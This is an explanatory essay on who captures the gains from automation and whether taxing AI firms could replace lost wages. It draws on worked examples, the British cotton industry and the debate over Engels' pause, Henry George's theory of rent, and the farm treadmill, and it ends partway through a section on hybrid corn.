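# Who gains from automation: consumers, firms, landowners or workers, and whether taxes on AI firms could replace lost wages

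## Four places a productivity gain can go

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It usually makes something cheaper to produce, and the saving can go to buyers as lower prices, to firms as profit, to owners of land and other scarce things as rent, or to workers as pay. How the saving is divided has become a practical question because artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of office work, and many people propose taxing the firms that sell it and giving the money to those who lose their wages. If machines take over most paid work, will there be enough profit to tax and share?

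Modern tax systems draw most of their revenue from labour income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this base may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. The extreme case is a wage collapse, a large, lasting fall in total labour income because machines do most work more cheaply. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* concludes that most of the replaced wages would become business profit if monopolists owned the AI systems, though corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.

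When AI firms compete hard, the savings from automation go into lower prices, and a tax on profit collects little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which discusses British tax policy, says that measures promoting such competition serve consumers but leave "nothing to tax". Some proposals for taxing AI firms instead use a token tax, which is a charge on units of AI output or use, regardless of the seller's profit.

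### Profit, normal return and rent

A productivity gain is the fall in the resources needed to produce a given output, valued in money. The part that reaches buyers adds to consumer surplus, the most a buyer would pay for something minus the price paid. Someone who would pay up to $120 for a chair and buys it for $100 has a surplus of $20.

The gain that stays with the firm has two parts, normal return and excess profit. Korinek and Lockwood define the normal return as the risk-adjusted return needed to bring about a particular investment. If a firm ties up $100,000 in equipment and investors want 8 percent for a risk of that kind, the first $8,000 of yearly profit is normal return, and anything beyond it is excess profit. Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A landowner who would let a factory stay for $1,000 a year but can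 charge it $5,000 earns $4,000 of rent. Korinek and Lockwood also count excess profit as a kind of rent, but separate names are useful here because excess profit goes to a firm's shareholders, while rent goes to whoever owns the land or the scarce chip.

A tax on the normal return discourages investment, while a tax on rent or true excess profit takes money that nobody needed as an inducement to invest. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a high return may only repay money that someone risked earlier. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe this problem with inventions. When many equally able people can try to invent something, competition drives the expected rent down to zero, but a few winners still collect enormous sums and most entrants get little. An official who looks only at a winner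 will see a large excess profit. The firm that pays a tax also does not always bear it, because a seller who can raise prices may shift the cost to buyers. Economists use the term "tax incidence" to describe who ends up poorer because of a tax.

### One machine and 1,000 units

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 units a year by hand, at a labour cost of $100 each, and sells them for $100 each, leaving materials aside. A machine then does the whole job for $40 a unit, including power, repairs, the machine itself and the normal return on it. If output stays at 1,000 units, the productivity gain is $60 × 1,000, or $60,000 a year.

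Suppose anyone can buy the machine. A firm that still charged $100 would lose its customers to an entrant charging $90. Competitors would keep undercutting each other until the price reached $40, where sellers earn only the normal return and buyers get the whole $60,000. Pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches another party, is then 100 percent. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, gives farming as a real industry of roughly this type, where productivity grew very rapidly without matching profits for farmers or farm equipment makers.

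If one firm owns the only machine, perhaps through a patent, its rivals still work by hand and cannot sell below $100. The owner charges just under $100 and takes the market. Buyers gain almost nothing, and the owner collects almost $60,000 of excess profit. The markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, is about 2.5. If the owner leases the machine to other firms, it collects that profit as a fee, and the firms using the machine report no excess profit.

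Most real cases lie in between. Nordhaus calls the fraction of the cost saving that an innovator keeps at first its appropriability, α, and writes the new price as

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where C₀ is the old cost and C₁ the new one. With α at 0.2, the value in one of his illustrative simulations, the price is $40 + 0.2 × $60 = $52. The innovator keeps $12,000 and buyers get $48,000. The innovator's part then wears away as patents expire and rivals imitate the design. At the 8 percent a year that Nordhaus assumes in that simulation, about $5,400 of the $12,000 would be left after ten years. (For the American economy as a whole he estimated a much smaller α.)

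The owner of a scarce input can take the gain even when anyone can buy the machine. Suppose the machine can run only beside a fast river, where there is room to make just these 1,000 units, and hand producers elsewhere supply the rest of the market at $100. The price stays at $100, and firms outbid one another for the riverside sites until a site costs an extra $60 per unit made there. The landowner receives $60,000 in rent, while the manufacturer earns a normal return, so the machine's saving wouldn't show in its accounts. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result for a whole economy. They find that if machine labour becomes abundant, land and other things that can't be reproduced eventually limit growth, and their owners collect all the rents. Owners of chips and power connections can also collect such rents for a while, but the rents shrink as people build more.

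Workers get a share of the gain if they have bargaining power. For example, the sole owner might need the staff's cooperation to install the machine, and in return give the workers it keeps for other jobs pay rises totaling $20,000. Excess profit would then fall to $40,000. If those workers could get only their old pay elsewhere, the rise is a worker rent, meaning pay above what the same worker could earn in another job. With free entry, there would be no excess profit to bargain over, because a firm paying an extra $20 per unit in wages could not sell at $40.

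| Case, with output fixed at 1,000 units | Price | Buyers | Excess profit | Rent to landowner | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | $40 | $60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovator keeps one fifth | $52 | $48,000 | $12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sole owner of the machine | just under $100 | almost 0 | almost $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarce sites, hand producers set the price | $100 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | 0 |
| Sole owner, staff bargain | just under $100 | almost 0 | almost $40,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

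A lower price usually attracts more buyers as well. Suppose they take 1,500 units at $40, and demand follows a straight line between the two prices. Buyers of the first 1,000 units save $60 per unit, as before. Buyers of the other 500 would have paid between $40 and $100 per unit, or $70 on average, so their average surplus is $30 per unit. This adds $15,000 of consumer surplus, for a total gain of $75,000.

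At the intermediate price of $52, buyers purchase 1,400 units. They gain $57,600 and the innovator earns $16,800. The remaining $600 of potential gain is lost because nobody makes another 100 units that people value at more than their cost. A sole owner would still charge close to $100, because at $90 it would sell about 1,083 units and earn about $54,000, less than it makes at the higher price.

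### The wages that disappear

The firm used to pay $100,000 in wages for its 1,000 units. It now spends $40,000 of that on the machine and its upkeep, so the gain is only $60,000. Even if a government taxed away the entire gain, the revenue would not cover the old payroll.

Whether the country gains depends on what the displaced workers do next. If they find other work that pays $100,000, they lose nothing and the economy is $60,000 better off. If they find none, other people gain $60,000, the workers lose $100,000, and the country has used $40,000 of machinery and power to get the same 1,000 units as before. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the winners from technical progress gain more dollars than the losers lose, since progress by definition expands what an economy can produce. This holds only if the freed labour finds a use. They add that even then the winners may never compensate the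 losers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, studied a case between these two. A firm saves most by automating jobs that pay well above what the workers could earn elsewhere, so firms tend to automate those jobs first. In American data for 1980 to 2016, they found that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than the workers' next-best alternative. In the example, the $100,000 wage bill would then buy labour worth about $74,000 elsewhere. The firm still saves $60,000, but the economy gains only about $34,000. The other $26,000 is worker rent that has passed to buyers or owners.

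For the United States as a whole, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) by 3 percent over the period, and that the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this gain. This assumes that the extra pay in those jobs came from bargaining, regulation or employers' wish to motivate staff. If it rewarded skills missing from their data, the offset would be smaller. They get similar answers from several indirect measures, including how much people lose when laid off and how rarely they quit.

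Lower prices do little for a person with no income. Suppose a displaced worker earned $50,000 and spent $1,000 of it on ten of these units. Under free entry the ten units would cost $400, which saves the worker $600 but doesn't replace the lost salary. If all prices fell by 60 percent, the worker could live as before on $20,000 from a worse job, a pension or a government payment, but with no money could not afford even the cheaper goods. Korinek and Stiglitz object to relying on antitrust policy alone because lower prices disproportionately benefit people who already have spending power.

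### What decides real pay

For a whole economy, the link between productivity and pay follows from the definitions. Total pay equals the value of output times the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Dividing by hours worked and by consumer prices gives

real hourly pay = output per hour × labour share × (price of output ÷ price of consumer goods).

Real pay rises by about 1.5 percent if output per hour rises 3 percent, the labour share falls 1 percent (from 60 to 59.4 percent), and the prices of what workers make rise half a percentage point less than the prices of what they buy.

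Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011), in *The compensation-productivity gap*, applied this accounting to American business outside farming. From 1947 to 2010, output per hour grew 2.2 percent a year and real hourly pay grew 1.7 percent. Before 2000, most of the gap came from the price term. In the 1990s this was partly because computer prices were falling and computers made up a larger share of what businesses produced than of what households bought. Fleck and colleagues stress that these relationships are definitional, not causal, so they show where the gap arose but not why.

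Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the share drops from 60 to 54 percent while output per hour grows by 20 percent, real pay rises by 8 percent, provided relative prices don't change. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that lowered the share raised output by more. They assume competitive markets. If the share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

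All of this concerns average pay. The Economic Policy Institute adds a term for inequality among workers, because the median worker can fall behind while high earners pull the average up.

### One firm, one industry, a whole economy

When an industry's prices fall sharply, most of its productivity gain can go to its customers. *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (Brill, Holman and colleagues at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017) compares 183 American industries between 1987 and 2015. In computer manufacturing, output per hour rose 16.0 percent a year. Hourly pay there rose 14.0 percent a year when adjusted for the price of the industry's own products, but fell 3.4 percent a year when adjusted for consumer prices. The two pay figures differ because computer prices plunged, so an hour's pay bought far more computers but less of everything else. Most of the gain went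 to buyers in the rest of the economy.

Comparing firms can also give a misleading picture of jobs. If the firm in the example cuts its price to $90, it wins customers and may hire drivers and sales staff while the hand producers lay people off. A researcher who compared the firms would conclude that automation creates jobs. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, studied plants, firms and industries separately in French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. To isolate automation's effect, they used productivity changes at foreign machine suppliers, which made automation more attractive to the French firms that already bought from them. A 10 percent increase in a firm's automation raised its employment by about 4 percent, and its competitors' employment fell.

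Employment rose across whole French industries too, but only in those that faced strong import competition, where French firms probably took much of the business from foreign ones. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect in more sheltered industries. They think this may explain why earlier research on the United States, where producers sell more to a large home market, found that automation reduced jobs.

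Other effects appear only across the whole economy. Buyers who save $60,000 spend it on something else, which creates work for other people. The displaced workers look for jobs outside their old industry, and their competition can lower the pay of people whose tasks have not been automated. To estimate the productivity gain, Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the fraction of tasks affected by the average cost saving on them. A 60 percent saving on tasks that make up 2 percent of the economy's costs raises productivity by about 1.2 percent. Using his exposure and savings figures for AI, Acemoglu estimated a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. A technology that did most paid work would make both the fraction and the saving far larger. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a related rule for the phase in which machines are replacing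 labour. A 1 percent improvement in automation then raises national output by 1 percent times the AI sector's share of output, or 0.1 percent when that share is a tenth and 0.6 percent when it is six tenths.

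## Cotton machinery in Britain, 1770 to 1860

In the early 1700s, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. By about 1795, workers with power-assisted machines could do it in 300 hours, as Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). The cotton industry grew from about 1 percent of British national income in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13.

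Many economists of the time thought that workers displaced by a machine would soon find other work. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but cheap yarn then created enough weaving work for former spinners to move into. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament that machines did not reduce the demand for workers. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he said his opinions had changed considerably. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

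Acemoglu and Johnson think that the misery of the hand-loom weavers changed Ricardo's mind. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws from 1819 and must have heard a good deal about it. Their claim is an inference from timing, since nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his mind. The economist John Barton put a similar argument to Ricardo in 1817, but Ricardo rejected it then. He may not have expected the harm to last. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his coauthors think Ricardo still believed that higher productivity would eventually increase saving and, with it, demand for labour.

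### Cheap yarn and ordinary profits

Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, in 1769. He and his partners made large profits for more than a decade. Competitors challenged the patent and copied the machine, and more entered the industry after the protection lapsed in the early 1780s. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* uses the account books of cotton firms to trace prices and profits in the years that followed.

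Cotton yarn prices fell steeply. Spinners grade yarn by count, the number of standard lengths in a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. After adjustment for the cost of living, a pound of 40-count yarn fell from 168 pence in 1780–84 to 20 pence in 1825–27. Very fine 100-count yarn fell from 761 pence in the late 1780s to 52 pence. By 1787 British producers were already asking the government for protection, because some Indian cotton goods were selling for 20 percent less than British producers needed to break even.

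Harley also worked out the cost of a standard piece of cotton cloth for printing. The spinning margin in the table is the price of the yarn minus the cost of the raw cotton in it, and the weaving margin is the price of the cloth minus the cost of the yarn. Each margin covers wages, equipment and profit at its stage.

| Years | Cloth | Raw cotton | Spinning margin | Weaving margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
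| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 1806–10 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1821–25 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

*Shillings per piece, adjusted for the cost of living.*

The price of the cloth fell by 39.2 shillings over the whole period, and 29 shillings of that was a fall in the spinning margin. Most of the fall in the margin had happened by 1800. Spinners had become far more productive, and competition made them pass nearly all of the saving on to buyers of yarn and cloth.

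The profit records fit this account. Cardwell and Birley supplied yarn to weavers working at home and sold the finished cloth. From 1777 to 1809 the firm earned an average of 11.4 percent a year on its capital, after deducting an allowance for the partners' work as managers. Before that deduction, its yearly results ranged from a loss of 10 percent in 1793 to a profit of 45 percent in 1795. Samuel Greg's water-powered spinning mill at Quarry Bank earned between 9.9 and 12.9 percent from 1797 to 1815, depending on how fast one assumes the machinery wore out. William Gray and Sons, who spun yarn in Bolton, recorded an average loss of £261 a year from 1801 to 1810, though probably after paying some interest and rent to the family. Long-term lenders to Cardwell and Birley received 5 percent. Harley judges that the owners' higher returns were no more than fair payment for their risk.

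Three firms are a small sample, and all three survived. Many rivals failed and left no such records, so the average cotton firm probably earned less. Wartime inflation also made the accounts look better by raising the book value of stock. On the other hand, the fewest records exist for the years when spinning margins were widest. Greg's accounts start in 1796 and Gray's in 1801, while Cardwell and Birley ran a hand-weaving business and owned little machinery. The evidence that excess profit had gone by the late 1780s therefore comes mainly from the fall in prices.

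A few people did become very rich, including Arkwright and the Peels, a family of cloth finishers. Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, never made a fortune from it, and the Peels' rivals Hargreaves and Livesey went bankrupt in 1788. Acemoglu and Johnson write that successful entrepreneurs earned huge profits, but the industry's average profit could still have been ordinary.

### The hand-loom weavers

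Inventors mechanized spinning a generation before weaving. Weavers worked by hand at home until well into the nineteenth century, and cheap yarn at first created a shortage of them. Their margin in the table rises from 6.1 to 10.9 shillings by the late 1790s, while the price of cloth falls. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer, later called the years from 1788 to 1803 a "golden age" and remembered whole families bringing home 40 to 120 shillings a week.

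Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, checked such memories against prices. He estimated a weaver's pay by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the price of cloth. Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, weavers earned more than labourers, sometimes two or three times as much. The extra pay was a worker rent that came from a sudden shortage of their skill.

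Hand-loom weavers' high wages did not last, because weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. The number of weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. A typical weekly wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, but was back at 75 pence in 1830. According to a calculation for a parliamentary committee of 1835, a weaver's weekly income bought on average 281 pounds of basic food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25.

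Acemoglu and Johnson connect this collapse with the power loom, but much of it happened before power looms were common. Hand weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and factories employed about 11,000 weavers. Harley attributes the earlier decline to new entrants to the trade and to the Napoleonic Wars, which repeatedly cut off export markets. The power loom explains more of what happened after 1820. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, and hand weavers could no longer hope that their pay would recover when trade did.

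Allen argues that hand weavers' high earnings helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks patented a version in 1803 that sent the shuttle across about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The slower machine could still be profitable because mills ran longer hours and employed women for less than hand weavers earned. A second machine, which stiffened the yarn with flour beforehand, let one worker tend two looms. Allen calculates that at 1800–14 prices, a loom needed about 38 passes a minute to return 15 percent on the investment. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 passes, a speed it did not reach until about 1822. Linen weaving provides a rough check on this argument. In Ulster, where wages were low, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although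 cotton power looms needed only small changes to handle it. Manufacturers there switched in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. The power loom is an early case of the pattern Acemoglu and Restrepo found in modern America, where firms first automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere.

Few weavers moved into the mills. Factory workers' weekly pay rose from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 pence in 1820, but fell about 10 percent after inflation, and their number grew only from 90,000 to 126,000. Weavers also disliked the work. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson discuss alongside Ricardo, wrote that weaving families had worked together at home, set their own hours, and resisted factory work until poverty forced them into it. Thompson also stressed workers' lack of power. They had no legal right to bargain together, fewer than one man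 in ten could vote before 1832, and mill owners in the same district agreed not to hire each other's former employees.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers who can't push for a share of productivity growth are unlikely to get one. Harley's accounts suggest a limit to how much cotton workers could have gained by pushing. A mill that earned an ordinary return had little excess profit to give up, so a large pay rise across the industry would have had to come mostly from higher cloth prices.

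Under the Poor Law, parishes paid for poor relief from a rate on local property rather than from mill profits. Some politicians also considered taxing the machines. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one MP complained in June 1820 that the power loom escaped burdens that fell on human labour. Hansard also records a debate on a petition from Manchester cotton weavers, in which an MP named Maxwell said he had once favoured a tax on the machinery that competed most directly with labour, but had come to doubt the idea and preferred to cut the taxes that labourers paid. In the same debate, George Philips argued that, at the current rate of profit, the men were generally better off than their masters.

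Weavers' petitions of the 1830s asked for other remedies. One that Hansard reports from 1830 sought a change in customs duties, and the MP who presented it warned that even a 2 percent duty on yarn would drive spinning abroad. Hansard also records that 10,000 people in and around Bolton signed a petition in 1834 for a parliamentary inquiry. A tax on each power loom would have resembled a token tax, since a mill would have owed it whether or not it made a profit. Because the industry had so little excess profit, mills would probably have passed most of the tax on to buyers through higher cloth prices. Those prices would have helped hand weavers compete for as long as foreign mills did not take the business.

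### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, examined the whole economy and found that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. Output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent.

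Allen estimates that capital's share of national income doubled, from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, and land's share also fell. The yearly return on capital, before depreciation, rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

Allen built a model to explain both the pause and its end. In the model, technical progress makes each worker more effective, so the economy has more effective labour for the same stock of buildings and machines. Capital becomes scarce and its return rises. How much this raises capital's share depends on how easily firms can substitute between capital and labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use only about 2 percent more capital per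 worker. A worker in a growing city needed a house, a street and a workplace, and extra labour could not replace them. Because substitution is so hard, the return on capital rises enough to increase capital's share.

The extra profit then starts to cure the shortage. Household budgets from the period show that workers on average saved nothing, so landlords and capitalists did all the saving. Allen estimates that

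investment ÷ national income = 0.138 × land's share + 0.196 × capital's share.

Investment is about 6.7 percent of national income if land and capital each receive 20 percent of that income, and about 9.2 percent if land receives 10 percent and capital 40. The actual investment rate rose from about 6 percent in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-nineteenth century the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages could rise along with productivity.

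When Allen reran the model with a constant population, wages almost kept pace with output, because Britain no longer had to equip so many new workers. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, there was neither growth nor a rise in inequality. He concludes that the pause in wage growth needed both fast population growth and new technology, and that it ended when saving caught up.

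The model reproduces the timing of the pause well, but there are two reasons for caution. Allen calculates profit by subtracting wages and land rents from national income, so an error in any of these three figures carries over into profit. He also derived the low elasticity of substitution from the change in income shares between 1770 and 1860, so the model would need a different elasticity if labour's share did not fall as he thought.

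### Did labour's share fall?

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks that wages grew faster and national income more slowly than Allen's figures show, which would make workers the main winners. In Clark's series, real earnings rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. Most of the disagreement about wages comes from the price index. Allen accepts that Clark improved some parts of it but thinks he made others worse, and an index that combines the best parts of both is much closer to the older one. Allen also objects that Clark's income estimates rely on rents for new leases, which rose faster than average rents during the wartime inflation. Even with Clark's wages, Allen finds a pause, though a less pronounced one. Acemoglu and Johnson show that estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wage and price series used.

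*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020; journal version 2022) is the more damaging reply to Allen because it keeps his wage data. Crafts first corrects the two famous figures. With Allen's own sources and methods, output per worker rose 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46 percent, and real wages rose 18 percent, not 12 percent.

Crafts measures pay against output prices, the measure that matters for labour's share, as well as against the cost of living. The two measures diverged in Britain because export prices fell more than the prices of what workers bought. Newer estimates of national income, which Allen did not have in 2009, include a price index for total output. Using that index, he finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose 43.9 percent and pay measured against output prices rose 39.8 percent. Pay measured against the cost of living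 rose only 27.1 percent.

These figures and the formula for real pay in the previous section imply that labour's share fell by about 3 percent from 1770 to 1840, while output prices fell by about 9 percent relative to consumer prices. The fall in relative prices therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between productivity and living standards.

Besides his own estimates of the income shares, Crafts lists three others. One is from Allen's later work with social tables, which are lists of social classes and their incomes made at the time.

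| Estimate | Years | Labour | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1800 to 1860 | 55.8 to 44.4 | 18.3 to 8.5 | 25.9 to 47.1 |
| Allen's social tables | 1798 to 1867 | 56.6 to 55.1 | 18.0 to 6.3 | 25.4 to 38.6 |
| Clark | 1800 to 1860 | 57.7 to 65.1 | 17.7 to 7.7 | 24.6 to 27.2 |
| Crafts | 1800 to 1860 | 55.8 to 60.2 | 18.3 to 8.5 | 25.9 to 31.3 |

*Percent of national income.*

In every row, capital's share rises and land's falls by more than half. Crafts calls the rise in profits a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. Only Allen's 2009 figures show a large loss for labour, and his later ones do not. Crafts's figures are imprecise. He takes the 1800 share as given and derives the rest from wages and output, and his figure for labour jumps to 65.3 percent in 1850 before dropping back. Still, the weight of the evidence is now against a large, lasting fall in labour's share.

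He adds that there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770, because most of the economy had hardly mechanized. Real wages were slightly higher in 1820 than in 1770, even though population was growing so fast that, by the pattern of earlier centuries, they should have fallen by about 25 percent.

### Why national profits rose when cotton's did not

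Cotton firms earned ordinary returns, yet capital's share of national income rose in every estimate. Part of the explanation is that the cotton industry was small. Even if mill owners had kept half of the industry's income, they would have received about 4 percent of national income in 1811–13, whereas capital's share rose by 14 percentage points between 1770 and 1860 in Crafts's figures. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of workers. Most of the profit in the national estimates came from elsewhere, including small businesses, houses and, from about 1840, railways.

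Much of the gain from cotton machinery went to foreign customers through lower prices. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014) find in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* that the industry sold about 60 percent of its output abroad by the 1850s. British export prices fell by about 44 percent relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. A British tax on cotton profits could not have recovered what foreign customers gained. In Britain, clothing was a small part of working families' spending, so cheaper cloth did little for them.

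War and bad harvests raised food prices early in the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen considers these events incidental because his model reproduces the stagnation of wages without them. The price gap in Crafts's data suggests that they may have mattered more, although that gap reflects cheap exports as well as expensive food. Over time, cloth exports also paid for imported food, so British workers recovered some of the gain that had gone to foreign buyers of cheap cloth. Clark and colleagues simulated a Britain almost cut off from trade and found that real wages would have been about 14 percent lower in the 1760s and more than a third lower in the 1850s.

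Capital's share could also have risen because Britain had more capital, with each pound earning a normal return. The share equals the rate of return times the ratio of capital to yearly output, so Crafts's figures allow a test. In 1770 a return of 9.8 percent on capital worth about 1.76 years of output gives a share of 17.2 percent. In 1860 a return of 16.9 percent on about 1.85 years of output gives 31.3 percent. The capital stock grew enormously, but only a little faster than output, so nearly all of the rise in the share came from the higher return.

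Owners could earn the higher return without a monopoly. In Allen's model, every firm faces competition, and owners gain because capital is scarce across the whole country. Cotton fits this model up to 1815, when the best accounts end. Quarry Bank's net returns of 10 to 13 percent are close to what Crafts's national rate of about 15 or 16 percent would be after depreciation. Mill owners were earning roughly what other owners of capital earned, and returns to capital in general had risen since 1770.

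A tax on the excess profit of cotton firms would therefore have raised little after the 1780s, while a general tax on income from capital would have had a large and growing base. But if Allen is right about saving, the general tax would have reduced investment. Suppose capital received 40 percent of national income, and the government took a tenth of that income and gave it to workers who saved nothing. By his equation, investment would have fallen from about 9.2 to 8.4 percent of national income. The workers would have been better off at once, but would have waited longer for the capital that eventually raised their wages.

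## Farm machinery, factories and land, 1870 to 1973

Landowners received a shrinking share of British income during the Industrial Revolution, but the American journalist Henry George expected them to gain the most in the end. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that poverty persisted while machines kept improving because "with increase in productive power, rent tends to even greater increase", which forces wages down towards a bare living. He wanted governments to tax that rent away.

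### When progress raises rent

George's argument starts from the poorest land in use, which is free because nobody else wants it. Suppose a worker can grow 60 bushels a year there and 100 on good land. Nobody will work on the good land for less than 60 bushels, so the wage is 60 and the landowner collects 40. If new methods double every harvest, the wage rises to 120 and the rent to 80. Landowners get the whole gain only if people also start farming worse land, such as land that used to yield 30 bushels and now yields 60. The wage then stays at 60, and the owner of the good land collects 140.

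George's argument therefore requires more than a fixed supply of land. Workers and capital must be able to move, so that they earn no more on good sites than on the poorest ones. Demand for land must also grow fast enough to push people on to worse sites, even though new methods get more out of each acre. George thought growing wealth would ensure this. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, his argument also relies on the confident expectation that land will be worth more later. Owners who expect this may hold good sites idle, which pushes everyone else outward.

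American farmland did not follow George's pattern for much of the early twentieth century. An acre cost $69 on average in 1920, $30 in 1933 and $74 in 1951. Consumer prices rose by about 30 percent between 1920 and 1951, so land became cheaper in real terms. Starting from 1920 exaggerates the fall, because that year was the peak of a wartime boom. But farming methods improved greatly over the same period. Peterson (1978), in *Returns to Investment in Agricultural Research*, reports that farm output per unit of input rose by more than a third between 1930 and 1950 alone. Better seed and fertilizer had much the same effect as extra land, and tractors freed the fields that had grown feed for horses and mules.

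In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) collected yearly house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices stayed roughly constant from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, while real wages rose a great deal. One likely reason is that railways, trams and cars increased the supply of usable building land by letting people live farther from their work.

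House prices then rose strongly, though much more in some countries than in others. Knoll and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War to land prices and the rest to building costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Steger, Knoll and Schularick (2015) found that land prices had roughly doubled in real terms over the previous 30 years, which also matters for the recent rise in capital's share of income.

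The postwar record supports part of George's claim. Landowners gained, but wages also grew quickly until the 1970s, so rent did not hold wages at a minimum. House prices are also an imperfect measure of rent, because falling interest rates raise the price of a site even if its yearly rent stays the same.

### The farm treadmill

Farmers who adopted better methods often ended up no richer. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process in 1958 as a treadmill, and the Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of farming, sets out its steps. Suppose corn sells for $1.00 a bushel, which just covers a farmer's costs and normal return, and a new machine cuts the cost to 85 cents. The first farmers to buy the machine still sell at $1.00 and earn an extra 15 cents a bushel, or $6 an acre if each acre yields 40 bushels.

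Other farmers see the profit and buy the machine too. Total output grows, and the price eventually falls to 85 cents. The early adopters earn a normal return again, and anyone still using the old method loses 15 cents on every bushel. Those farmers can buy the machine, which only restores their normal return, or sell their farms. Then another improvement arrives and the process starts again.

When farms produce more food, the price has to fall a long way to sell it all, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Easter and Norton, in *Potential Returns from Increased Research Budget for the Land Grant Universities*, used National Academy of Sciences estimates to work out the effects of a 3 percent rise in American corn output. The farm price of corn would fall by 3.1 percent, so farmers as a group would earn slightly less in total from selling more corn. Cheaper feed would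 also lower the retail price of chicken by 1.2 percent and of beef by 0.9 percent.

Government support can stop the price from falling, which changes who gains. If the government guarantees $1.00 a bushel, the extra $6 an acre lasts. Farmers then compete for land until the yearly rent on an acre rises by $6, and a buyer who wants a 5 percent return will pay $120 more for that acre. Whoever owned the land when the support began keeps the gain. A farmer who buys later earns only a normal return and would lose the $120 if the support ended. George's prediction can come true in a protected industry because the guaranteed price keeps the saving from reaching buyers of the crop.

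It is hard to measure how much farm support has gone into land prices. Since 1997, the price of American cropland has risen almost 5 percent a year and that of pastureland less than 3 percent. Crop farmers get more support, which may explain the difference, but export demand for grain was also strong.

### Who gained from hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, is the best-studied farm innovation of the period. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) estimates that it yielded 15 to 20 percent more per acre than older varieties. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and began where they expected to sell the most seed. Hybrids made up a tenth of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. Southern farmers competed with larger northern harvests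 for years before they had good hybrids of their own.

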